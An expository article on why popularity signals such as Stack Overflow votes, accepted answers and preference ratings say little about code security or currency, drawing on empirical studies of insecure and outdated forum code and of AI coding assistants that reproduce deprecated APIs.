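# Popular but insecure code: the gap between human approval and technical correctness

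## What approval records and what makes code correct

Popularity and technical correctness are separate properties of code. Programmers approve of code when they upvote it on a forum, mark it as the accepted answer to a question, keep it in a project or choose it over an alternative, usually because it works. Working code is often good code, but well-liked code can also leave a program open to attack or call a function that its library has retired. Researchers have documented this gap on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The gap also matters for AI coding assistants, which are trained on public code and on people's judgements of the assistants' output.

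### A certificate error and its popular cure

A common Stack Overflow exchange begins when a programmer writes Java code to fetch a page over HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. The server identifies itself with a certificate, a file that ties its name to an encryption key. Normally a certification authority, an organisation that browsers and programming languages trust, signs the certificate after checking who runs the site. This server is a test machine with a self-signed certificate, which no outside organisation has verified, so Java rejects the connection. The program stops with an `SSLHandshakeException` and the message "PKIX path building failed", which means little to a newcomer.

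The blog post *Disable Certificate Validation in Java SSL Connections* (2009) reproduces this error and offers the same fix as many forum answers. Java passes each certificate to an object called a trust manager, whose method `checkServerTrusted` should raise an exception if the certificate is bad. The fix is a trust manager in which that method has an empty body, so it never raises an exception and every certificate passes. The programmer pastes it in, the error disappears, the page loads, and the programmer accepts the answer. "Thanks, that fixed it for me," wrote one reader under the blog post. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) concluded that many Stack Overflow users voted for such code mainly because it was simple and cleared connection errors.

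The asker could observe all of that, but not how the program behaves when someone interferes with the connection. GitHub's *TrustManager that accepts all certificates*, a help page for a code-scanning tool, describes the attack. An attacker intercepts the connection and presents a self-signed certificate in the real server's name. The program calls the empty method, which throws no exception, so the connection goes ahead. The attacker can now read whatever the program sends and alter the replies. The attacker has to get into the path of the traffic, for example by corrupting the lookup that turns a site's name into an address, so being on the same network is not enough. The traffic stays encrypted, but with a key the attacker holds, and nothing unusual appears on the screen.

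The programmer can repair this safely by loading that one self-signed certificate into a key store, a file or object that holds certificates, and telling Java to trust only what is in the store. This takes more lines of code and a copy of the certificate, but it also removes the error, and in ordinary use it looks the same as the unsafe repair.

### Three standards

The asker checks whether the page arrives, which tests functional correctness, meaning that the code does what the task asks on the inputs it should handle. Security is a separate standard, because code that works in ordinary use can still have a flaw that lets an attacker do something the owner did not intend. Specialists classify such flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue hosted by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. The trust-all code falls under *CWE-295*, "Improper Certificate Validation".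 The catalogue describes its entries as weaknesses that "can become vulnerabilities", so code may contain a weakness that nobody can attack.

The remaining standard is currency. Code is current if nothing since it was written, such as a new library version or a newly published attack, has made it unsuitable. The most common sign that code is no longer current is a deprecated API, which is a library function or interface that the maintainers advise against using and may remove.

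Code can meet any one of these standards and fail another, as a few small programs show.

| Program | Functionally correct | Secure | Current |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Java download program as first written, which stops at the self-signed certificate | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same program with a trust manager that accepts everything | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same program, trusting only the one certificate in its key store | Yes | Yes | Yes |
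| A Python 3.12 program that calls `threading.currentThread()` | Yes | Yes | No |
| A Python 3.11 program that calls `ssl.wrap_socket()` to reach a server | Yes | No | No |

The asker's original program was secure but didn't work, so the quick answer was welcome. The Python rows come from the release notes, *What's New In Python 3.12*. `currentThread()` is just an old spelling of `current_thread()`, and a program that uses it may break in a later version. `ssl.wrap_socket()` is more serious. Python's maintainers deprecated it in version 3.7 and removed it in 3.12, and the notes call any package that still uses it "broken and insecure" because the function does not check that the server's name matches its certificate. The notes cite CWE-295, the same entry that covers the Java example. The call still works in version 3.11, with no visible sign of the danger, but in 3.12 the program fails until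 somebody fixes it.

So a deprecation notice by itself says little about danger. Most of the removals in those notes are renamed functions and tidied-up modules.

### Where the standards are hard to apply

MD5 is a function that turns any file or text into a 128-bit fingerprint. Comparing MD5 fingerprints is a reasonable way to check whether a download arrived intact, since random damage will almost never leave the fingerprint unchanged. The same function call is a security flaw when a login system uses it to store passwords. An attacker who steals the stored fingerprints can run likely passwords through MD5 and look for matches, and because MD5 is fast, the attacker can try enormous numbers of them. *Secure Coding Practices in Java* (Meng, Nagy and colleagues, 2017) lists PBKDF2, bcrypt and scrypt, which are deliberately slow, as better choices for passwords. Chen and colleagues also judged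 hash functions by their use when labelling Java code, and classed MD5 as insecure for credentials and digital signatures. Even for checking downloads, MD5 protects only against accidental damage, because an attacker can construct two different files with the same fingerprint.

Chen and colleagues found an answerer who had posted almost the same encryption code twice, once with the cipher AES in ECB mode and once in CFB mode, because the two askers had requested different modes. ECB encrypts each block of data separately with the same key, so identical blocks come out identical and patterns in the original show through. The answerer, who had a high reputation on the site, did not mention this, though a warning would have taken only a sentence. The ECB answer is functionally correct because it does what the asker requested, but it is still insecure. The asker may have had to match an older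 system that already used ECB. That would be a good reason for the answer and would put the blame on the older system, but the data would be just as exposed.

Disabling certificate checks in a throwaway test is harder to classify. Suppose the test and the server both run on one laptop, the data are invented, and the developer deletes the code the same afternoon. The code contains a weakness from the CWE catalogue, but an attacker has no practical way to exploit it and nothing worth stealing, so it is hard to call it a security flaw. However, test code tends to stay in use. Meng and colleagues quote a developer who wanted the shortcut "for debugging purposes only", and they cite earlier research in which a lot of such code reached production. They advise leaving the checks on even in testing. That is perhaps strict for the laptop test, but it is right for a forum answer, because strangers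 will copy the code into programs that the answerer never sees. An answer that offers the shortcut without a warning should therefore be labelled insecure, whatever the original asker did with it.

Some approved code turns out to be insecure only when someone later discovers a flaw. For years, many systems kept SSL 3.0, an old protocol for encrypted connections, as a fallback for servers that did not support its successor, TLS. In 2014 researchers published an attack called POODLE, in which the attacker makes the TLS connection fail so that the two sides fall back to SSL 3.0. A design flaw in how SSL 3.0 pads messages then lets the attacker decrypt them. An answer from 2010 that left the fallback on was already vulnerable, but nobody had published the flaw. The answer is now considered both outdated and insecure, though its early voters could hardly have known about the problem.

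A post's age explains only some insecure code. Among 17 insecure posts from 2008 and 2009, Chen and colleagues counted six that used MD5, six that trusted all certificates and four that used TLS 1.0. They attributed the problem to attacks that came to light in 2011 and 2012. That is a fair explanation for TLS 1.0, but not for the code that trusted all certificates, because a trust manager that accepts every certificate was already unsafe when it was posted.

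### What each approval signal records

An approval signal is any record that a person liked or kept a piece of code. Common signals differ in who gives them and how much that person has had a chance to see.

| Signal | Who gives it | When | What that person has seen by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted answer | The asker | Typically within a day | Usually, whether the code cleared the asker's own problem |
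| Score | Forum users with voting rights | From minutes to years later | Anything from a quick read to long use, plus the votes and accepted mark already there |
| Reputation | Other users, through votes and acceptances | Over the author's whole time on the site | The author's earlier posts, on any subject |
| Pairwise preference | A paid rater or a user | After reading two outputs | Both outputs side by side, sometimes with the result of a run |
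| Accepted suggestion | The programmer at the keyboard | Often seconds after the code appears | A few lines on the screen, normally before any run |
| Code kept in the project | The developer or team | Days to years later | How the code behaves in ordinary use, and the results of any tests or review |

None of the people in the table has necessarily seen the code under attack. Ordinary use tends to reveal functional faults because something visibly fails, but a trust manager that accepts every certificate can stay in a project for years without causing a noticeable problem. The fact that developers have kept a piece of code is therefore fairly good evidence that it works, but much weaker evidence that it is safe.

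Stack Overflow's approval signals are public, and researchers have studied them for years. Registered users can answer any open question, the asker can mark one answer as accepted, and other users vote answers up or down. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) explains that a post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, so an answer with 60 upvotes and 10 downvotes has the same score as one with 50 upvotes and no downvotes. Votes also affect the author's reputation. According to *Awareness and Experience of Developers to Outdated and License-Violating Code* (2018), an upvote on an answer earned its author ten points and an acceptance fifteen. Reputation is not separated by topic, so points from answers about page layout still count in full when the same author answers a question about encryption.

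For most of Stack Overflow's history, a user needed 15 reputation points to vote up and 125 to vote down, but neither threshold tested whether the voter knew anything about security. Stack Overflow announced in *What's new at Stack Overflow: November 2025* (2025) that it had opened voting to all users through "free votes". Its *Community Products roadmap update, November 2025* (2025) explains that the thresholds had helped against spam but kept newcomers from taking part.

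Stack Overflow deliberately discourages downvotes. Its post *The value of downvoting or how Hacker News gets it wrong* (2009) explains that a downvote slightly lowers the voter's own reputation, and that five downvotes cancel the effect of one upvote on the author's reputation. By March 2009 users had cast 1,251,020 upvotes and 122,141 downvotes, about ten to one. The rule discourages spite, but a specialist who spots a flaw can take only one point off a score to which dozens of satisfied users have each added one. The specialist can also leave a comment, but this does not change the score. Users can edit answers, and the site keeps every version, as *RAG-Reflect* (2026) describes. Votes stay with the post after an edit, so an answer may carry approval that people gave to an earlier version of its code.

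The asker chooses an answer early, and that choice affects what follows. *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers* (2021) cites evidence that first answers can arrive in around 21 minutes and that acceptance typically follows within a day. In that time an asker can see an error disappear but can seldom learn much about attacks. Some askers also start out misinformed. Meng and colleagues describe one who defended MD5 against other users' advice and ranked hash functions exactly backwards, with MD5 as the strongest.

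Once an asker accepts an answer, later voters lean towards it. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) compared votes before and after acceptance on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. Voters already tended to favour the answer that the asker would go on to accept, and they favoured it even more once it was marked as accepted, especially when a question had many answers. The answer itself had not improved in the meantime, so acceptance and score are not independent opinions. The study still suggests that a high score may be the better guide to quality, because voters seemed to rely less than askers on shortcuts such as an answer's position on the page.

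Voters sometimes overrule the asker. Stack Overflow awards its Populist badge for the highest-scoring answer to a question when it has more than double the score of an accepted answer with more than ten points. Stack Overflow's *What's new at Stack Overflow: March 2026* (2026) reports that 21 users earned the badge in February 2026 and that some of the winning answers replace outdated solutions. But activity on the site is falling, which leaves fewer chances for correction. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) reports that new questions fell from 207,169 in March 2014 to 969 in September 2026. The votes therefore now largely reflect what programmers thought years ago.

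That archive can still reach people through AI coding assistants. In pretraining, the first stage of building an assistant, a model learns to predict text and code from a very large collection that may include forum pages and public projects. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model to make the real continuation a little more likely. Code that programmers copied widely can appear more often in the collection, so its popularity can influence the model even without labels showing which code people liked.

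Preference training comes later and uses approval directly. People compare outputs, often two answers to the same request, and record which they prefer. Training then makes the preferred kind of output more likely. Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, that learns from those choices to score any output, so that training can continue without a person judging every example. For the certificate question, the two outputs might be the empty method and the longer repair with the key store. Both clear the error, so a rater who does not know what `checkServerTrusted` is for has no obvious reason to choose the longer one.

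## Votes, accepted answers and the security of forum code

In Stack Overflow answers about Java security, Chen and colleagues found no sign that votes or acceptance reflected how secure the code was. Insecure answers did not tend to score lower than secure ones, and askers did not accept them less often. The average scores are easy to misread as showing that voters prefer insecure code.

### How the Java study worked

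Chen and colleagues began with more than 40 million posts. They kept answers to questions with tags such as `java`, `ssl` or `cryptography`, then used a program called Baker to pick out code that calls a security library. This left 25,855 snippets, too many to check by hand. So they ran a clone detector, which finds near-identical pieces of code, and kept only snippets with at least one near-copy in the collection. They read all 8,690 that remained.

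They labelled the code using a fixed list of rules. A snippet counted as insecure if, for example, it accepted every certificate, used the broken cipher DES, had the encryption key written into the source code, or hashed passwords with MD5. If it used a security library and broke none of the rules, it counted as secure. An answer counted as insecure if it contained at least one insecure snippet. Almost two thirds of the snippets were irrelevant to security. The rest came from 1,429 answers, of which 785 were secure and 644 (45%) were insecure.

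The 45% figure applies only to the sampled answers, which had more views than those left out and contained code that people post repeatedly. Such code may differ from code that appears only once. A snippet labelled "secure" can also still have a flaw that is not on the list. Still, readers are most likely to encounter code that is often viewed and repeated, and the sample is large enough to compare the two kinds of answer.

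Code for encrypted connections was by far the least secure, with insecure code in 355 of 505 answers about SSL and TLS (70%). The largest group of insecure near-copies was a trust manager that accepts every certificate, which appeared in 32 answers. Askers accepted 13 of these answers. Only one answer warned readers not to use the code in production, six others had at least one comment about the flaw, and the remaining 25 had no warning.

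The largest group of secure code contained 65 near-copies of a snippet for logging an Android app into Facebook. Askers accepted 18 of them (28%, against 41% for the trust manager). Most of the Facebook answers were relevant but did not solve the asker's problem. The trust manager reliably clears a certificate error, which may explain why askers accepted it more often.

The researchers found 109 users who had posted the same code under more than one question, 49 of whom had repeated insecure code. One Android expert with 17,700 reputation points posted nine insecure snippets, seven with an outdated version of TLS and two that trusted all certificates. Nothing in the user's profile suggested bad intent. Reusing old code is an easy way to earn reputation, but it also spreads mistakes that nobody has pointed out.

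### What acceptance and reputation reveal

Askers had accepted 536 of the 1,429 answers, and 239 of those (45%) were insecure, the same share as in the whole sample. Askers accepted 38% of the secure answers and 37% of the insecure ones, so in this sample a reader could not use the accepted mark to judge whether an answer was secure.

Reputation was a slightly better guide to security. Stack Overflow gives users with at least 20,000 points extra editing powers and calls them trusted users. Of their 208 answers in the sample, 71 (34%) were insecure. Chen and colleagues present this as evidence that reputation is unreliable, and a reader who relied on it would indeed go wrong about one time in three. But their totals imply that 47% of everyone else's answers were insecure, so reputation may carry some information. Across the whole sample, people who wrote secure answers had significantly more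 reputation, but the difference was tiny by the measure the researchers used.

### Why the average scores mislead

Insecure answers had an average score of 14, and secure answers 5. Readers who see these figures in the Java study's abstract could easily conclude that voters favour insecure code. Even *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security* (Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags, 2021), two of whose authors had worked on the Java study, summarised it as showing that insecure posts were "most often associated with higher view counts and scores".

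But a handful of high-scoring posts can raise an average. If 100 secure answers and 99 of 100 insecure answers each scored 5, and the remaining insecure answer scored 905, the averages would be 5 for the secure answers and 14 for the insecure ones, as in the study.

Chen and colleagues therefore also used the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the answers by score and checks whether one kind tends to rank higher. A single very popular answer hardly affects the result, because the top answer ranks first whether it scores 50 or 905. The test gave a p-value of 0.97. If secure and insecure answers had the same pattern of scores, chance alone would produce a difference in ranks at least this large 97% of the time. The gap between the averages therefore probably comes from a small number of very popular insecure posts. As the researchers suggest, some of these may be old posts that have had longer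 to collect votes.

The differences in views and comments were statistically significant but very small. The researchers measured their size with Cliff's delta, which takes every possible pair of one insecure and one secure answer and subtracts the share in which the secure answer has the higher figure from the share in which the insecure answer does. Zero means no tendency either way, and 1 means that every insecure answer has a higher figure than every secure one. For views, delta was 0.10. Leaving ties aside, a random insecure answer would have more views than a random secure one about 55% of the time. For comments, delta was 0.07. The researchers class anything below 0.147 as negligible.

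The table gives the results by topic.

| Topic | Share of answers that were insecure | Average score, secure | Average score, insecure | p-value for scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connections (SSL/TLS) | 70% | 7 | 18 | 0.24 |
| Encryption with one shared key | 46% | 5 | 7 | 0.29 |
| Encryption with a public and a private key | 6% | 5 | 8 | 0.17 |
| Hash functions | 29% | 5 | 14 | 0.26 |
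| Random numbers | 48% | 1 | 21 | 0.04 |
| All answers | 45% | 5 | 14 | 0.97 |

Random-number code is the exception. Its insecure answers tended to score higher than the secure ones, with a large delta of 0.58, and their lead in views was even larger. A typical flaw is starting the random-number generator from a fixed value, which lets an attacker predict its output. However, the topic made up only 2% of the sample, or about 30 answers, so a few popular threads could account for the result. The researchers also ran 30 such tests, and one or two would be expected to give p-values below 0.05 by chance even if security and popularity were unrelated.

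Votes carried almost no information about security in these data. The practical advice is not to rely on the score, as it would be if voters preferred insecure code. But in that case a low score would be a good sign, and it isn't. Voters seem to have judged something else, probably whether the code worked.

### Evidence from Android, C++ and Python

By contrast, *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017), an earlier study of Android code, found that secure answers had a higher average score than insecure ones, 4.8 against 4.4. The study compared only code that was also found in Android apps, and it reported the averages without a significance test. Even a statistically significant gap of 0.4 points would be of little use to a reader.

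Their figures for warnings are more surprising. Insecure answers that carried a security warning averaged 15.5, while those without one averaged 6.2. This is probably because widely read answers collect more votes and are also more likely to reach someone who notices the flaw, not because warnings attract votes. The view counts fit this explanation, at about 16,500 for answers with a warning and 10,000 for those without. The figures need some caution, though, because the average for all insecure answers (4.4) is lower than the averages both with and without warnings, which is impossible if all three describe the same set of answers.

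*An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (Verdi, Sami and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,325 answers that projects on GitHub, a site for hosting code, had linked to. The answers were extremely popular, with an average score above 82. After 868 hours of manual review, the team identified 99 vulnerable snippets in 69 of them. One was a short function that generated a random string by choosing each character from a list of 62 letters and digits, but it counted the invisible marker that ends the list as a 63rd character. Whenever the function picks that marker, the string ends early. A 20-character string has about a 27% chance of being too short, which is a serious fault if a program uses it as a password.

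The count of 99 is somewhat uncertain because the reviewers often disagreed. Their agreement before discussion was 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and a larger group settled the cases by majority vote. The most common category was "bad coding practices", which includes much code that nobody could attack. Even so, the study shows that real flaws such as the short password can remain in answers with very high scores.

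*A Study of C/C++ Code Weaknesses on Stack Overflow*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, covered far more code by using Cppcheck, a static analysis tool, which searches code for flaws without running it. Cppcheck flagged about 2% of the C and C++ answers that contained code. When the researchers checked 100 of the reported flaws by hand, 85 were real. The tool recognises only 59 of the 89 types of weakness listed for these languages, so the true share is probably higher than 2%. In 93% of the flagged snippets, the weakness was present from the first version.

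Rahman and colleagues searched Python answers for calls to functions that programmers often use insecurely. Zhang and colleagues report that the study found at least one such call in 7.1% of answers. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), who later repeated the study in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, give the original figure for accepted answers as 9.8%, so acceptance was no sign of safety in Python either.

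| Study | Code examined | How the researchers looked for flaws | Share with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Repeated Java code that uses security libraries | By hand, with a list of rules | 45% of answers |
| Fischer and colleagues (2017) | Android code that uses security libraries | By hand, with a similar list | 31% of snippets in answers |
| Rahman and colleagues | Python answers to questions that GitHub projects cite | Search for risky function calls | 7% of answers |
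| Verdi and colleagues | C++ answers that GitHub projects cite | By hand | 5% of answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | C and C++ answers with code | Cppcheck | 2% of answers |

These percentages do not show that Java programmers are more careless than C++ programmers, because the studies examined different kinds of code. The Java and Android studies covered only code that uses security libraries, where mistakes are easy to make and are security flaws almost by definition. The others included code for sorting lists and reading files. Even the two teams that studied security libraries used different definitions of insecure code. For example, Chen and colleagues counted the ageing hash function SHA-1 as insecure for digital signatures, while Fischer and colleagues (2017) did not.

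The studies agree better on approval signals. DICOS, Hong and colleagues' detector for insecure code in C, C++ and Android posts, flagged 1.67% of accepted answers and 1.99% of the others. The results on reputation are mixed. Rahman and colleagues found no difference in reputation between users who had posted insecure Python code and users who had not, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that users with more reputation contributed less flawed C and C++ code.

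### Repeating the studies on newer data

Most of this evidence comes from data collected between 2016 and 2020. Users have since edited old answers and added new ones, so Jallow and Bugiel repeated six studies on data from 2022 or 2023. Four of the six gave significantly different results. The Java study by Chen and colleagues was not among those repeated.

The Python result is the easiest to interpret because Jallow and Bugiel first ran the original program on the original data and got the same numbers. On the newer data, the share of questions with at least one insecure answer fell from 18.1% to 4.9%, and the share of accepted answers with insecure code fell from 9.8% to 2.2%. However, the number of snippets open to code injection, in which an attacker makes a program run commands they choose, rose from 2,319 to 5,734. Reputation still made no meaningful difference.

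When Jallow and Bugiel repeated Zhang and colleagues' study of C and C++ snippets, the number of flagged snippets rose from 11,748 to 30,254, while the number long enough to study grew by only 30%. Zhang and colleagues had reported improvements in 30% of the flawed snippets that users had revised once and 42% of those revised three or more times. In the repeat, these figures were 3% and 7%. Jallow and Bugiel used a newer version of Cppcheck and left out a filtering step because the original software was no longer available, so some of the change may come from the tools. The remaining study with different results concerned JavaScript, and most of the problems it counted were matters of style, such as missing semicolons.

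DICOS's results changed the most. The detector compares the first and latest versions of a post for changes to security-related function calls, the order in which the code runs, and security words in the surrounding text. If it finds at least two of these three kinds of change, it flags the post, on the assumption that someone has fixed a flaw. Hong and colleagues had reported a precision of 91%, the share of the flagged posts they checked that were insecure. Jallow and Bugiel checked 1,788 flagged posts from the newer data and found that only 194 were insecure, a precision of 11%.

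They blame the fall on changes in Stack Overflow's code. That may be part of the cause, but the published software also had bugs and unfinished parts. When they ran it on the edition of the data that Hong and colleagues had used, it flagged 26,550 posts, compared with the 12,458 reported in the original paper, so the program evidently did not behave as described even before the data changed. Figures that depend on this detector are therefore doubtful. In the repeat it flagged 7.7% of accepted answers and 6.6% of the others, but with a precision of 11%, most of those flags would be false.

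The findings on Java cryptography held steady for the older code. The extended version of *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (2025) follows 2,370 of the snippets that Fischer and colleagues (2017) had labelled, including 687 insecure ones. Over the next seven years, users fixed nine of the insecure snippets. They also added almost 25,000 answers on related topics, but the researchers could not measure whether newer answers are any better, because the program that Fischer and colleagues had used to classify code was not available.

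Nine fixes out of 687 is a very low rate for a site that lets users edit each other's answers. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that few users know enough cryptography to spot and repair such mistakes. They also used a keyword-based tool to search for comments about security and found them on more than 3.1 million posts, but only about 98,000 of those posts had also received an edit that its author described as security-related. The true difference is uncertain because the tool produces many false positives and many editors leave no description, but the figures do suggest that people often point out a problem without fixing the code.

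### How forum code reaches software

An insecure answer does little harm if nobody uses it. Fischer and colleagues (2017) tried to measure use by searching 1.3 million free Android apps for code that matched Stack Overflow snippets. They compared the code's structure as well as its text, so that copies with small changes would still match. They found matching security code in 200,672 apps (15.4%), of which 196,403 contained at least one insecure snippet.

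Those numbers don't prove mass copying, because one snippet accounts for most of them and it is the hardest to trace. A trust manager that accepts every certificate appeared in 180,388 apps, while all the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941, or 3.4% of the apps. The trust manager's methods are empty, so there is no structure to compare, and the researchers had to match it by method names. Java fixes those names, so any empty trust manager would match, whether the developer got the idea from Stack Overflow, a blog or a colleague.

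Matching code from questions, where people often paste what they have already written, appeared in 198,347 apps, while matching code from answers appeared in 40,786. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove where the code came from. The study is strong evidence that a very large number of apps did not check certificates, but much weaker evidence that Stack Overflow was the reason.

GitHub offers better evidence of where code came from, because programmers sometimes link to the answer they used. Verdi and colleagues found 2,859 links in GitHub files to the 69 answers with vulnerable code. In their abstract, they count each link as a reuse of a vulnerable snippet, but a link alone does not show that someone copied the flawed part. When they searched the files for sequences of words that indicated the flaws, they found 287 files that seemed to contain them. Developers had fixed the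 problem in 34 of these, and the other 253 were still vulnerable.

The researchers then sent 174 reports to the projects and received 15 replies. None of the developers who replied disputed the flaw, but only two said they had fixed it. Eight chose to keep the code because, they said, it would never be exposed to the internet. That may be true of their own programs, but others can reuse the code in programs that are exposed.

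For *You Get Where You're Looking For* (2016), Acar and colleagues surveyed 295 developers and then watched 54 students and professionals write Android code in a laboratory. Chen and colleagues report that most developers turned to search engines and Stack Overflow for security problems. Fischer and colleagues (2017) add that the participants preferred code that worked to code that was secure. That preference would also explain why votes indicate so little about security.

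Many developers start with a search engine, so its ranking can decide which answers they see. Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags asked 192 developers to search for help with three encryption tasks in Java, then checked the Stack Overflow pages that Google returned, classing each page by its top answer. The first three results had a 22.8% chance of including an insecure page and a 9.2% chance of including a secure one. The researchers' collection contained 2,057 insecure pages and 1,671 secure ones, so the larger number of insecure pages explains only part of the difference.

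The order of Google's search results closely followed Stack Overflow's votes. On a standard measure where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.89 against a ranking by votes but only 0.45 against a ranking by security. Pages with highly voted answers tend to appear near the top, so votes can affect developers who never look at vote counts.

The researchers next tested whether changing the search ranking would lead developers to write more secure code. They built a version of the search engine that moved insecure pages down and pages with complete, secure examples up. Then 218 developers wrote three short programs, some using the new ranking and some using Google's. In the group with Google's ranking, about 84% of clicks on pages with a security label went to insecure ones. The new ranking changed what people clicked on, but the developers who used it did not write significantly more secure code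 overall.

In the group with the new ranking, people who searched more than the typical participant solved an average of 1.9 of the three tasks securely, compared with 1.6 for those who searched less. In the group with Google's ranking, the average stayed around 1.6 however much people searched. This difference between the groups was statistically significant. Participants chose how much to search, so the heavier searchers may already have been more careful, though extra care did not help those who had Google's ranking. The researchers also could not stop people from consulting other sources.

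They also tried a simpler ranking that put insecure pages at the bottom and ordered the secure ones by votes, though they did not test it on developers. It scored 0.86 for closeness to the ideal security ranking, against 0.89 for their full method. Votes may therefore still help readers choose among secure answers once someone has identified the insecure ones.

Once a reader has opened a page, the score seems to matter less. In *The impact of surface features on choice of (in)secure answers*, van der Linden, Williams and colleagues (2022) studied how 1,188 people chose between answers in threads they had not taken part in. The amount of explanation affected their choices, but the score and the accepted mark had no significant effect. Participants' accounts suggested that they trusted an answer because of how it looked, whether or not the code was secure or even worked. Readers can therefore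 prefer a well-explained insecure answer to a secure one that offers only a few lines of code.

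## Outdated answers and deprecated APIs

A high score is also a poor guide to whether code is still current. An answer that collected 200 upvotes in 2012 still has them today, although the voters judged the code against that year's library versions. Most of them cannot withdraw their votes, because Stack Overflow locks a vote after a few minutes unless someone later edits the post. A new answer with the current function starts from zero and usually appears further down the page.

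SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, used to include `scipy.histogram`, a function that counts how many values fall into each of several ranges. SciPy's maintainers deprecated it and later removed it because it duplicated `numpy.histogram`, from the library NumPy. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI models, uses this change as an example. The table shows what happens when a program sorts the values 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 into three ranges.

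| Call | SciPy before the deprecation | SciPy after the deprecation | SciPy after the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| `scipy.histogram` | Counts of 1, 2 and 3 | The same counts and a warning | The program stops with an error |
| `numpy.histogram` | Counts of 1, 2 and 3 | The same counts | The same counts |

Code that calls a removed function fails visibly, but code that calls only current functions can still install an old version of a library that has known security flaws. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI model that wrote working code and specified version 41.0.3 of `cryptography`, a Python encryption library. The developer sees no error or warning when installing that version, but it has seven entries in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list of flaws in particular products.

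### Obsolete answers on Stack Overflow

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied what happens to outdated answers in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*. They searched for comments containing "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date", and excluded threads in which the same word appeared in the question or an answer, since those might be about an obsolete technology. This gave them 52,177 answers. They checked a random sample of 669 by hand and found that 75% were obsolete, then drew more until they had 669 obsolete answers to study in detail.

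In 58.4% of the 52,177 cases, the comment appeared within 24 hours of the answer. The researchers concluded that more than half of the obsolete answers were probably out of date when first posted. This is reasonable for these answers, because libraries rarely deprecate a function within a day of someone recommending it, but it may not hold for obsolete answers in general. New answers get the most attention, so an answer that goes out of date after five years may never receive a comment, and this method would miss it.

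Users updated only 20.5% of the 669 obsolete answers and posted a new answer in 6.3% of cases. These responses took 118 days on average. Users updated an even smaller share of outdated answers about internet standards. They had updated only 611 (5.7%) of the 10,793 answers that mentioned a standards document that a newer one had replaced. Some of this neglect does little harm, because 63.8% of the obsolete answers in the sample still worked for people with older software.

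About 44% of the 52,177 answers were marked as accepted, and the researchers found no case in which the asker accepted a different answer after the comment.

Even a good correction can go out of date. In one thread, an answerer recommended the C# class `SoapFormatter` for saving and restoring data. Three minutes later, a commenter pointed out that it was obsolete and recommended `BinaryFormatter`. Microsoft has since disabled `BinaryFormatter` in .NET 9 because an attacker who controls the saved data can use it to run commands. A reader who follows the correction today gets code that fails or, on an older version of .NET, is open to attack.

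### Why models favour the older call

An AI model trained on years of public code has far more examples of the old function than of its replacement. Suppose that at some point in a program, 90% of the examples in the training data use the old function and 10% use the new one. If the model gives the old function a probability of *q*, its average training penalty is −0.9 log *q* − 0.1 log(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *q* is 0.9. The model therefore learns the proportions in the data. But an assistant that always picks the most likely continuation will write the old function every time, even though only 90% of the examples use it.

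A deprecation notice in the training data may do little to change this, because it might appear on a few pages while the old function appears in thousands of projects. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, collected cases in which three small coding models repeatedly produced deprecated functions. Maintainers had deprecated all of those functions before the training data ended for two of the models, and 70 of 76 for the third. The training data was therefore recent enough to include the replacements for nearly all of them.

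*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the usual baseline, matched 145 deprecated functions from eight Python libraries with their replacements and tested which of the two models used when completing code. Ashik and colleagues report that the models used deprecated functions 25% to 38% of the time. One of the models, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, did so 37.4% of the time, according to Lin and colleagues. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are more useful as a starting point than as an estimate for current assistants.

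### Writing code for a particular version

Many projects have to stay on an old library version, so the newest function is not always the right one. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 problems, each tied to a specific version of one of 26 Python libraries. The versions came out between 2014 and 2023, so most of the models had probably seen them in training, and the difficulty was in matching the code to the version. The largest commercial models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved about half of the problems.

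One problem requires a chart made with version 0.13.0 of the seaborn library. GPT-4o mini set the smoothing with the `bw` argument, which that version had deprecated in favour of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. The answer failed the test because it used the old argument. A failure in this benchmark can therefore mean that the code was out of date, even if it would have run.

Adding documentation pages retrieved from a prepared collection raised GPT-4.1's score modestly, from 48.5% to 58.5%. Retrieval found only about half of the relevant pages, so better retrieval might have helped more. Showing the model the error from a failed test raised its score to 63.4%.

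GPT-4o solved 49.1% of the problems on its own but only 24% to 34% when it worked as an agent with a web search tool. When the agent could also run its code, it solved 33% to 50%. The agent also worked in several steps instead of answering at once, so the search results may not be the only reason for the drop.

### When the documentation contradicts the model

A developer can paste the new documentation into the prompt, but the model may still write the older code it learned in training. Ashik and colleagues tested this on 11 models with 270 changes to Python libraries, all released after December 2023, when the models' training data had already ended. The models were old and mostly small, and included several versions of CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder as well as GPT-4o mini.

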